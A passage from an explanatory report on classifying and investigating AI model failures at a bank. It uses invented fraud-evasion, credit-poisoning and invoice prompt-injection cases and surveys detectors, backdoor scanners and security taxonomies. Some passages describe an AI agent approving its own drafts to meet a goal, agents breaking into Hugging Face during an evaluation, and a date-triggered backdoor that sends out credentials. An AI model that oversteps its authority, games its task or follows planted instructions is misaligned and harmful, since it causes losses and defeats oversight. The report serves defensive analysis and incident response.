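Recovery differs most. After the password theft, the bank can block the account and restore the database from a backup. Restoring the fraud model from a backup would not help, because the backup is identical to the file in use. In the credit case, every copy the supplier delivered has the same fault.

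The supplier therefore has to retrain the model, and retraining works only if the supplier finds the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) compared retraining with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen examples. When the developer had identified only some of the poison, retraining from scratch on the remaining data removed just 40.68% of its effect, because the missed examples reintroduced the trigger. An existing unlearning method removed 83.41%, and a new one removed 93.72% while reducing accuracy by an average of 1.41%.

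Unlearning isn't reliable enough to accept without testing, however. *MUBox* (2025) tested many unlearning methods on an image classifier, assuming the developer already knew which examples were poisoned. Most removed a backdoor and kept the model accurate, but five did not. When the poisoning consisted of flipped labels, one method could no longer preserve accuracy after the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Before accepting a repaired credit model, the bank should at least run test applications that name the favoured employer.

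Switching to a clean model doesn't correct past decisions. In the credit case, the bank needs to rescore the applications from all 14 months, including those of borrowers who are still paying. In the assistant case, it should search other invoices for hidden text. In the fraud case, it must label the 4,000 payments as fraud in its own data, or the next round of training will use them as examples of legitimate payments.

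### How it differs from an error

Models often fail without any attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues list several ways this happens, including incomplete testing and use in conditions that differ from the tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI audits, separates attacks from unintentional failures because they call for different expertise. Threat modelers study what an opponent might do, while quality assurance staff check whether the product works.

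*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, but a model's output doesn't show intent. An honest customer who spends €150 at midday may get the same score as the criminal. The fraud case differs from other fraud because the criminals designed their payments to get low scores. Intent to steal doesn't distinguish it, since all fraud is deliberate.

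In penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a wrong output as a successful attack only if the tester shows that a realistic attacker could cause it and that it defeats a purpose the system is supposed to serve. If there is no feasible route for an attacker, they call the result a "non-security model failure" and suggest that it may belong with quality assurance. This works in a test because the tester plays the attacker. After a real loss, however, a missing route may only mean that nobody has found it yet. In the credit case, for example, the supplier holds the evidence, so a bank should treat "ordinary error" as a provisional label until someone has checked that evidence.

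They also recommend running the system without the malicious content and then with it, and repeating both runs because a language model's output can vary. The bank could do this with the invoice. If the wrong account number appears only when the hidden text is present, the text caused the error. The comparison doesn't identify who wrote the text, though there are few innocent reasons to hide a payment instruction from human readers.

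#### Where the errors fall

Ordinary errors occur wherever the model happens to be weak, and they harm some customers and benefit others. An attacker causes errors they can profit from. In the credit case, the bank lost 83% of what it lent to people who named the same employer, a loss rate that ordinary consumer lending doesn't produce.

A cluster isn't proof of manipulation, because an employer's collapse could also make many of its staff default. In that case, the borrowers would have had real jobs, and most would have kept up their payments until about the time the employer failed.

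#### What happens after a fix

Criminals change their behaviour to get around a correction, whereas customers don't try to bring back an ordinary error once developers have fixed it. If the bank lowers its threshold so that it blocks payments of €150, criminals may try €120. The same thing happens with AI agents. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) warns that simulated attacks can expose new weaknesses even in systems that withstand known attacks.

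If losses gather just below the new threshold soon after the bank moves it, someone is very likely adapting to it, since drift would not be expected to follow a threshold. If losses do not gather there, that is only weak evidence against an attack. The criminals may have moved to another bank, or whoever poisoned the credit model may no longer have access to the training data.

### Whether existing cyber categories are enough

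Some specialists think these events already belong in cyber security as integrity failures, as Vassilev's definition implies. Siva Kumar and colleagues put evasion and poisoning under integrity too. Microsoft rates the severity of AI flaws with a supplement to the scale it uses for other software flaws. Some AI vendors add their AI products to existing schemes that reward people for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of those schemes, found that vendors are most likely to accept a report about AI when it states which security property the flaw violates. A separate category would also make it harder to compare these events with other security incidents.

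This position has wide support. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that the most common view was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. That is weak evidence about categories, since many comments came from companies and trade associations that would have to comply with any new framework. Microsoft wanted to extend existing frameworks, but both Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic said that current US incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report broad agreement that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting.

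Others see a more fundamental difference. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, told NIST that threats to AI agents differ from traditional software threats in kind and not merely in degree. Sell, an executive at the risk managers' association GARP, writes that generative and agentic AI bring risks that fall "outside traditional cyber frameworks". He offers no evidence for this, and one of his examples, data integrity, is a core concern of traditional cyber security.

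Allahbakhsh and colleagues make the more careful case. They distinguish a system's resources (its files, accounts and servers) from its models' behaviour and the purpose that behaviour serves. A conventional attacker takes control of a resource. In their example, an attacker instead plants text on a web page that a security team's AI assistant will read, and the assistant then plays down a serious alert. The attacker has not touched the team's accounts, servers or model, but the assistant has failed at its job. They therefore want testers to count an attack as successful if it makes a model behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. They present this as extending conventional testing, and accept that taking over a resource will remain the most important route of attack in many systems.

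The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Evasion doesn't modify the system, so it doesn't meet their definition, even though they classify it under integrity. To include it, they would need to define integrity as correct output, which is a definition based on behaviour.

#### The fraud case as a test

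The criminals in the fraud case had only a customer's normal access, so the case counts as an integrity breach only if integrity means correct output. But by that definition, every ordinary fraud that a model misses is also a breach, so the category must also require that someone set out to fool the model.

Even that condition covers some familiar conduct. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long split their deposits to stay below the limit. Banks treat this as a money laundering problem, not an attack on their reporting software. Anyone who calls the fraud case a cyber event has to explain how avoiding a learned threshold differs from avoiding a written one. The best answer is probably that a bank knows in advance what a written rule will miss, whereas criminals may understand a model's gaps before the bank does.

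The behavioural approach is also difficult because the result depends on how the bank describes the model's purpose. The model did its job if the purpose is to block every payment that scores above the threshold, but it failed if the purpose is to stop criminals from repeatedly getting fraud through by adjusting their payments. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that testers of high-impact systems should define the purpose beforehand. A bank that defines it only after a loss can choose the wording that produces the label it wants. Their paper also relies on a single hypothetical example and doesn't test whether different assessors would reach the same verdict.

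On balance, "integrity" is a good enough heading for all three invented cases, but a poor guide to what to do next. A responder who takes it to mean altered records would find none in the fraud case and might close the file. David C similarly argues that prompt injection fits an existing security category, but that the fix people expect from the comparison with SQL injection doesn't work. Banks can keep the category if they change its instructions so that responders first record whether anyone altered anything.

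### When nobody manipulated the model

An AI agent can also do harm without an attacker. NIST's request for comments distinguishes the threats from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors from those posed by uncompromised models. One example of the latter is specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its task in a way nobody wanted.

Suppose the bank tells its invoice assistant to clear all overdue invoices by the end of the day. The assistant discovers that it can mark its own drafts as approved, does so, and sends €85,000 to the wrong account. The loss is the same as in the assistant case, but there is no hidden text. As the Foundation for American Innovation told NIST, an agent can depart from its authorised purpose even with valid credentials and properly granted permissions. Researchers at Princeton University add that an agent can be a threat without having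 a mistaken goal, because agents often produce different results when they repeat a task under identical conditions.

The bank may well treat such an event as a security incident, but it isn't a model integrity failure. Investigators need to ask why the assistant could approve its own drafts, and whether its instructions or training encouraged it to do so, because there is no malicious input to find or poisoned data to remove.

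In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. This was likewise a different kind of event, because the agents exceeded their authority without an outsider manipulating them. For Hugging Face, it was also a conventional breach, since the agents entered systems they had no right to use.

The boundary is less clear when agents work together. Hayum and colleagues note that one agent's output can become another's input. If an agent that has exceeded its authority writes an instruction and a second agent follows it, the second agent's input was manipulated, but not by a person. A record that states only whether an outsider was involved would miss this, so it should also name the source of the instruction.

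## Detecting the failure and establishing its cause

A bank can't trace a manipulation to its source until something prompts it to look. In the credit case, nothing did for 14 months, although the bank had security logs, model monitors and loan records the whole time.

### What the bank's monitoring would show

Banks usually run several kinds of monitoring, and the three cases leave different traces in each.

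| Source | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security logs | Valid payments and no intrusion | Nothing at the bank, perhaps an intrusion at the supplier | A normal login by the employee who approved the payment |
| Model performance and drift monitors | Little until the bank labels the payments as fraud | A change too small to notice | Nothing, unless someone checks drafts against supplier records |
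| Fraud and complaint data | Disputes from cardholders, perhaps weeks later | No complaints, since the borrowers wanted the loans | A query from the unpaid supplier |
| Notices from the model's supplier | Nothing, if the bank built the model | Possibly a warning that the training data is unsafe | Possibly a warning about the technique |
| Logs of prompts and tool calls | None exist | None exist | The hidden text and the request for a payment |

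Performance monitors compare a model's predictions with what happened later. They are slow for lending, because a borrower has to miss several payments before the bank counts the loan as a default. They are also weak at detecting small manipulations. Suppose the bank approved 160,000 of the 400,000 applications it received in the 14 months. Even if all 120 manipulated loans defaulted, the overall default rate would rise by only 0.075 percentage points.

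The same loans stand out if the bank groups its results by employer, but checking so many groups produces false alarms. If the bank tracks 5,000 employers and raises an alarm for any result that chance would produce 1% of the time, it will get about 50 false alarms per round of checks. The supplier can find the pattern more easily because it may have results from several banks, but it has commercial reasons to wait until it is sure.

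For an assistant, the bank needs a log of the tool calls as well as a transcript of the conversation. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The two copies in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. The resulting agent made the extra call only when the date was in 2026. Since the poisoned examples had the same replies as the clean ones, the replies alone would be unlikely to reveal the theft.

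### Measuring drift

Loan outcomes take time to arrive, so banks also look for drift in inputs and scores, which they can measure straight away. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares recent scores with those from a reference period. An analyst divides the reference scores into bands, often ten with equal numbers of applicants, and works out what share of recent applicants falls into each:

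PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of reference applicants in band i, aᵢ is the share of recent applicants in that band, and Σ means the sum over all bands. If the shares are identical, the index is zero. As a rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 counts as stable and a value over 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose a downturn moves 5% of all applicants from the top band to the bottom one. The bottom band grows from 10% to 15%, which adds 0.05 × ln(1.5), or 0.020. The top band shrinks from 10% to 5%, which adds −0.05 × ln(0.5), or 0.035. The index is 0.055, which still counts as stable.

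Suppose the poisoning in the credit case lifts 120 of the 400,000 applications from the bottom band to the top. The bottom band then holds 9.97% of applicants and the top band 10.03%, and the index is about 0.000002. Chance differences between one month's applicants and the reference group would produce an index of around 0.0003. If the bank lowered the alarm level enough to catch the manipulation, random variation would also set off the alarm. Zeng and colleagues list the robustness of monitoring signals among the field's open problems.

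### Why approval rates and random reviews fail

The approval rate gives no better warning. The 120 wrong approvals raise it by 120/400,000, or 0.03 percentage points. The bank receives about 28,600 applications a month, and an approval rate of 40% measured on that many has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 28,600) ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical gap between a measured rate and the underlying rate due to chance alone. The shift in the credit case is about a tenth of one month's standard error. About nine wrong approvals occur each month, and it would take about 165 in one month to move the rate by two standard errors, a common threshold for raising an alarm. Pooling all 14 months reduces the standard error to 0.08 percentage points, which is still more than twice the shift.

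Manual review does somewhat better. If staff re-examine a random 1% of applications, the chance that the sample contains none of the 120 manipulated ones is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. There is a 36% chance that it contains exactly one, which a reviewer will probably put down to ordinary error. The chance of finding two or more, which might lead someone to compare them, is about one in three.

### Testing for a trigger

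The bank can also test the model directly. Let p be the fraction of possible test cases that contain the trigger. One random case misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. In the credit case, p is 120/400,000, or 0.0003, so the tester needs about 10,000 random applications.

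A computer can score that many cases quickly, but the tester still has to notice the fault among about 4,000 approvals, of which perhaps three were wrong because of the trigger. With a language model, random testing has almost no chance of even hitting the trigger. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random three-token string matches once in 125 trillion tries, so the tester needs about 375 trillion strings. No number of tests run with a 2025 system date would have activated the *SilentCall* backdoor.

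Targeted tests start from a guess about the trigger. A tester could take 20 applications that the credit model refuses and score each one again with every employer name in the bank's records. With 5,000 names, that makes 100,000 scores, and the trigger would be the name that turns refusals into approvals. If the guess is wrong and the trigger is, for example, a job title, this test finds nothing. If the trigger combines the employer with one of 1,000 postcodes, the tester needs 100 million scores.

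### How well automated detectors work

#### Prompt injection

A prompt injection detector is usually a small model that screens each document or tool output before the assistant reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on two sets of simulated assistant tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled as injected every output that changed. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions with attacks inserted.

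These are the results for six of the detectors:

| Detector | False alarms at default setting, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms, AgentDojo / τ-bench / BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% / 100.0% / 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 90.8% / 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% / 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 72.2% / 15.2% / 4.0% |
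| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% / 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% / 0.7% |

In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the assistant to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the maximum. At its default setting, it would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks, none of which involved anything malicious. PIGuard did extremely well on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which makes that result less impressive. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of assistant tasks, was trained on text that resembles tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between the tests and the training data checked.

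A bank should therefore test a detector on its own invoices. False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks, and Liu found that a detector's false alarm rate on one set of assistant tasks was a fair guide to its rate on the other, which wasn't true of the share of attacks it caught. Measuring the false alarm rate still takes a large sample. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but by the 3/p calculation that is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/339, or 0.9%.

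Because attacks are rare, most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Suppose the assistant reads 100,000 invoices a year and ten contain injections. A detector that catches 82% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about eight of the ten and about 1,000 harmless invoices. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so an alarm is reason to check the invoice, but not enough to record an attack. Liu tested only fixed, published attacks and expects lower detection rates against attackers who adapt to the detector.

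*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focuses on harmless text that looks like an attack. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. It still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics that Shire and Kim drew from public sources. None of the three detectors they trained themselves could, at any threshold, keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figures don't predict false alarm rates on ordinary invoices. They are more relevant if the assistant also reads the security team's email.

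#### Backdoors

A tester looking for a backdoor has no suspicious document to start from, so they have to examine the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme on this problem run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

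A detector's success could depend on how reliably the backdoor worked. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result from the same detectors was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, however. An unreliable backdoor could still be good enough for a loan fraudster, who can submit another application if the first one fails.

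Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts without an attacker's involvement. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans, such as when a model always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan in the same way as a planted one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with special formatting tokens, extracts memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then ranks them as possible triggers, partly by how much each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the model's output more predictable. The paper behind the scanner, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that this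 kind of prompting can often recover a full poisoning example, including the trigger.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and claims a low false-alarm rate, though its announcement gives no figure. The scanner needs the model file, so a bank can't use it on a model it reaches only through a supplier's online service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of only the scanner's first step, which relies on memorisation, using a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor, which suggests that triggers without a fixed wording are harder to recover.

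Some false-alarm rates hold only for the conditions in which researchers measured them. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual changes in a fine-tuned model's parameters. In one run it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models. A bank may not know what learning rate its supplier used. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a detector called BEAT similarly missed a type of backdoor that didn't fit its designers' assumptions.

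Other methods need only the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one that feeds each output back in as the next input. Across six models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. If the rounds were independent, a tester would need about 140 of them for a 95% chance of success. The method also gave a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models (0.17%). At that rate, the chance of a false alarm over 140 rounds is about one in five. Both false alarms involved the same model, so the risk probably varies a lot between models.

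Detecting a backdoor while it is operating may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a language model's internal activations to recognise when a backdoor was active, with a median AUROC of 0.993. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites similar results from probes trained without the hidden trigger, but cautions that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

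None of these tests involved a credit model trained on tabular data. Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for one kind of AI often fails on another. In the credit case, targeted tests are probably the bank's best option.

### Deciding between attack, drift and error

Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks, so a failure that matches a listed attack may still have a non-malicious cause. The bank has to test the competing explanations against each other.

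#### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone retrains or replaces the model, the bank should copy the model file, the threshold and the inputs in the exact form the model received them. It should hash each copy and record who made it and when, so it can later show that nobody has altered the evidence. For an assistant, the bank also needs the system prompt, any retrieved documents, the log of tool calls and the settings that control randomness.

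If a supplier hosts the model, the bank should immediately ask the supplier to keep that version, because a routine update could replace it. In the credit case, the supplier must also keep the training data. The bank should still block further losses without delay, since it can stop using a model without deleting it.

#### Replaying the inputs

The bank then runs the preserved inputs through the preserved model. If the outputs differ from those on record, the cause may be in the surrounding software, such as a faulty data feed, and the event may not be a model integrity failure. If the outputs match, the analyst changes one element of the input at a time. In the credit case, replacing the employer's name turns approvals into refusals, which shows that the model relies on the name.

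Testing a language model takes several replays. If a hidden instruction works 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing it, and the analyst needs nine replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Replay is less useful in the fraud case because the payments get the same low scores as before, which confirms only that the model hasn't changed.

#### Comparing with another model

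An earlier version of the model can help date the fault. If last year's version rejects the 120 applications and the current one approves them, something changed in between. If both approve them, the bank still can't rule out data poisoning, because it may predate both versions.

A model that someone else trained on different data avoids this problem. If it refuses the same applications, the fault is probably specific to the supplier's model. If the cause were drift, both models would probably do well on older applicants and worse on recent ones. The comparison is weaker evidence against evasion, because an input that fools one model often fools another.

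#### Tracing the data and the money

Replay shows that the model relies on the employer's name, but not how it came to do so. The supplier should find every training record that names the employer and check where it came from, when it arrived and whether the recorded outcome is true. If someone added records of invented borrowers who repaid their loans, the cause was data poisoning.

But suppose the records are genuine, and 30 employees of a sound company really did repay. The model has then learned a natural shortcut. The failure is evasion if the 120 borrowers exploited that shortcut on purpose, and an ordinary error if they benefited by luck. The losses are the same either way, so the bank can't tell which happened from its loan records alone.

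The bank should also look for links between the people who gained. Shared phone numbers, a common broker or loans paid into the same account suggest an organised group. The fact that someone gained proves little by itself, because any wrongly approved loan benefits somebody. It would be stronger evidence if borrowers had falsely claimed to work for the employer, since this suggests they knew the employer's name mattered.

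For the credit case, the bank might expect results like these:

| Check | Data poisoning | Drift | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the employer's name and replay | Approvals become refusals | Little effect | Approvals may become refusals, if the model learned a shortcut |
| Run an earlier version | Refuses the applications, if it predates the poisoning | Makes similar mistakes on recent applicants | Depends on when the error arose |
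| Trace the training data | False records, perhaps from one source | Genuine records that are out of date | Genuine records with gaps or accidental mistakes |
| Look at who gained | People with links to each other | No connected group | No connected group |

### Recording the cause and reopening the record

The bank will often have to write its first record of the incident before these checks are complete. If the form has only a box for the cause, the analyst must either leave it blank or claim more than the evidence supports. It would be better to record the most likely cause, the analyst's confidence in it, the evidence so far and the evidence still missing.

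The confidence levels need fixed meanings, or two analysts will use them differently. A bank might use "suspected" when the pattern of losses fits an attack, and "probable" when replay and at least one other check support it. It could reserve "confirmed" for direct evidence, such as invented training records. In the credit case, the first entry might list data poisoning as "suspected", because 120 bad loans share an employer, and note that nobody has examined the supplier's data yet.

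The evidence should include detector results, the detector's version and its false-alarm rate on comparable models. Some scanners have a verdict for uncertain cases. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" when it found an anomaly but no clear harmful action. A bank would be wrong to record such a verdict as a confirmed attack. A scan that finds nothing should also be treated as weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, unless the detector has a record of finding the kind of backdoor in question.

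The bank should decide in advance what will reopen a record, such as a supplier's notice about the same model version, the discovery of a trigger, criminal charges or a report of similar losses at another bank. The analyst should then add a dated revision, leave the original entry in place and work through the classification again, because a new cause can change which team is responsible and whether the bank has to report the event. If the supplier discovers that a clerk mislabelled the data by accident, the analyst should remove the event from the count of attacks.

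When the bank reopens one record, it should also search for others involving the same model version. In the credit case, the bank will already have recorded some of the 120 loans as ordinary bad debts and closed those records months before anyone suspected the model. It needs to link these loans to the event, or it will understate the loss.

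## Classifying the failure in security taxonomies

After an analyst records a likely cause, the security team can add codes from public schemes so that other organisations can recognise the same kind of attack. Some of these schemes describe attacks and others describe product flaws, so an event can have an attack code but no flaw code. None of the schemes was designed to classify losses.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the attack catalogue ATLAS and the weakness list CWE, and helps run CVE, the register of specific flaws. OWASP is a foundation whose volunteers write guidance on software security. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the severity score CVSS.

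| Scheme | Question it answers | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | What kind of attack was it, and what did the attacker want, know and control? | March 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | What did the attacker do at each step? | A new release every month |
| OWASP lists | Which risks should developers of this kind of application deal with first? | 2025 for language models, 2023 for other machine learning |
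| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | What general type of weakness made the attack possible? | 5.0, October 2026 |
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Which specific flaw, in which product? | Rules 4.2.0, August 2026 |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe is the flaw technically? | 4.0, November 2023 |

### NIST AI 100-2: the attacker's goal and means

NIST AI 100-2, the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies an attack by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage at which it happens (training or deployment), and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

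Attackers can have three goals against predictive systems. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. This category includes poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, so the insurance experiment with randomly flipped labels belongs here, even though the model kept producing predictions. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model fail at its purpose and produce the output the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, restricted information about the model or its training data leaks.

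Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which someone gets round a model's restrictions to obtain harmful material. Two Cisco employees worked on the catalogue, and the company gives the example of content that supports a cyber-attack. The assistant case doesn't fit this goal, because the attacker wanted the bank to act on a wrong output and had no use for the output itself.

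The fraud case is a deployment-stage attack on a predictive system, and its goal is an integrity violation. The criminals could submit payments and see the result, which the catalogue calls query access. They knew little or nothing about how the model worked internally, so the attack was black-box. An attack with full knowledge of the model is white-box, and one with partial knowledge is gray-box. These labels suit research, where the experimenter decides what the attacker knows, but after a real loss the bank will often have to record the attacker's knowledge as "unknown".

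The catalogue also has an index that gives each class of attack an identifier. Cisco explains that this makes it easier for other documents to refer to a class. The fraud case falls under NISTAML.025, black-box evasion.

The credit case is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) if the 120 borrowers really worked for the employer, and backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) if they only wrote its name on the form. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the inputs. An analyst who looks up "data poisoning" could easily choose NISTAML.013 by mistake, but for predictive systems that class appears only under availability breakdowns.

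In the assistant case, the attack is indirect prompt injection, which has the same identifier, NISTAML.015, under availability, integrity and privacy. That identifier alone doesn't show whether the attacker wanted a wrong payment or a copy of the bank's files, so the analyst should add NISTAML.02, the code for integrity violations.

NIST still lists the March 2025 edition as final, but it has announced an error on page x, where the index begins. A bank that copies identifiers into its records should check them against the main text.

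Every class in the catalogue assumes a deliberate attack, so the code should carry the same confidence level as the recorded cause.

### MITRE ATLAS: what the attacker did

ATLAS divides an attack into steps. Each step has a tactic, which is what the attacker was trying to achieve, and a technique, which is how they did it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes ATLAS as modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

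MITRE ATLAS is growing quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025, and Vectra AI counted 84 and 56 two months later. EC-Council, which certifies security staff, more recently counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The contributors credited there include JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds and Standard Chartered, so some banks already have a say in what ATLAS covers. Because the codes change so often, a bank should record the ATLAS version next to each code.

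The fraud case falls under AML.T0015, Evade AI Model. As PromptRiskDB reproduces it, the entry mentions malware detection and deepfakes that fool biometric checks but not payments. However, it covers any crafted data that stops a model from identifying something correctly. The technique appears under the initial access, defense evasion and impact tactics. Defense evasion fits best because the criminals were getting past a control.

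ATLAS covers little of the rest of the fraud, such as how the criminals obtained the cards or moved the money. MITRE has a separate Fight Fraud Framework, which MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* presents as a shared way for fraud and cyber teams to describe incidents. A bank could classify the evasion under ATLAS and the other steps under the fraud framework.

The credit case falls under AML.T0020, Poison Training Data. The text in PromptRiskDB gives two ways for poisoned data to get in, through a compromised supply chain or after an attacker has entered the developer's systems. If someone broke into the supplier's database, the break-in needs its own ATT&CK codes. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for company networks in the October version. The ATLAS entry also describes a trigger that activates the planted fault later, but that detail would not apply if the attacker had favoured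 a real group of employees.

The assistant case falls under AML.T0051.001, the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection. BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, used the same code in an exercise with an assistant that treated every document it retrieved as trustworthy.

#### A code with a misleading name

The ATLAS technique AML.T0031, Erode AI Model Integrity, fits none of the three cases, despite its name. MITRE D3FEND's *Erode AI Model Integrity* reproduces the definition, in which an attacker feeds a model bad inputs to lower its performance, so that the organisation gradually loses confidence in it and wastes time and money on repairs. In the fraud case, by contrast, the criminals wanted the bank to keep trusting its model.

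This mistake already appears in the ATLAS-coded threat list that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, publishes. Under *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, the list uses AML.T0031 for an attacker running commands on a user's computer. That threat combines prompt injection with a bypass of the approval step and has nothing to do with eroding confidence in a model. A count of AML.T0031 events across several organisations would therefore combine quite different kinds of event.

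#### Maturity describes the technique

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. A feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a realized one has appeared in a real attack. PromptRiskDB lists both evasion and training-data poisoning as realized. The grade helps a bank decide which attacks to prepare for, but it isn't evidence of what happened in a particular case. Even though someone has poisoned a model in a real attack, the bank's supplier may have made an honest mistake.

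### The OWASP lists: which risks come first

OWASP publishes short ranked lists for developers. Its 2023 list for machine learning ranks input manipulation first (ML01) and data poisoning second (ML02), according to csbygb's *OWASP ML and LLM*. Its list for language model applications starts with prompt injection (LLM01), which CyberDefenders' *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning* calls the top risk for language models.

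These codes are easy to assign because each case matches one of the entries, but they are coarse. LLM01, for example, covers both direct and indirect injection. OWASP's longer guide, the AI Exchange, has separate sections for the two kinds of injection and for evasion that depends on earlier data poisoning.

A risk's rank reflects how much it worries the people who compile the list, across all applications of that type, so it doesn't indicate how severe a single event will be. The assistant case involved the top-ranked risk for language models and cost the bank €85,000, while the credit case involved the second-ranked risk on its list and cost €1.2 million.

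### CWE: the type of weakness

CWE is a list of general mistakes in the design or writing of software and hardware. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, released on 28 October. Entries can now state the phase of an AI system's development in which a weakness arises, which should make it easier to separate faults in training from faults in use. Version 4.21 keeps an older format for organisations that have not adapted their software.

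Prompt injection has its own CWE entry, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralising an input means making any instructions in it harmless before the program uses it. CWE lists prompt injection as a kind of command injection (CWE-77), in which outside input changes a command that a program runs.

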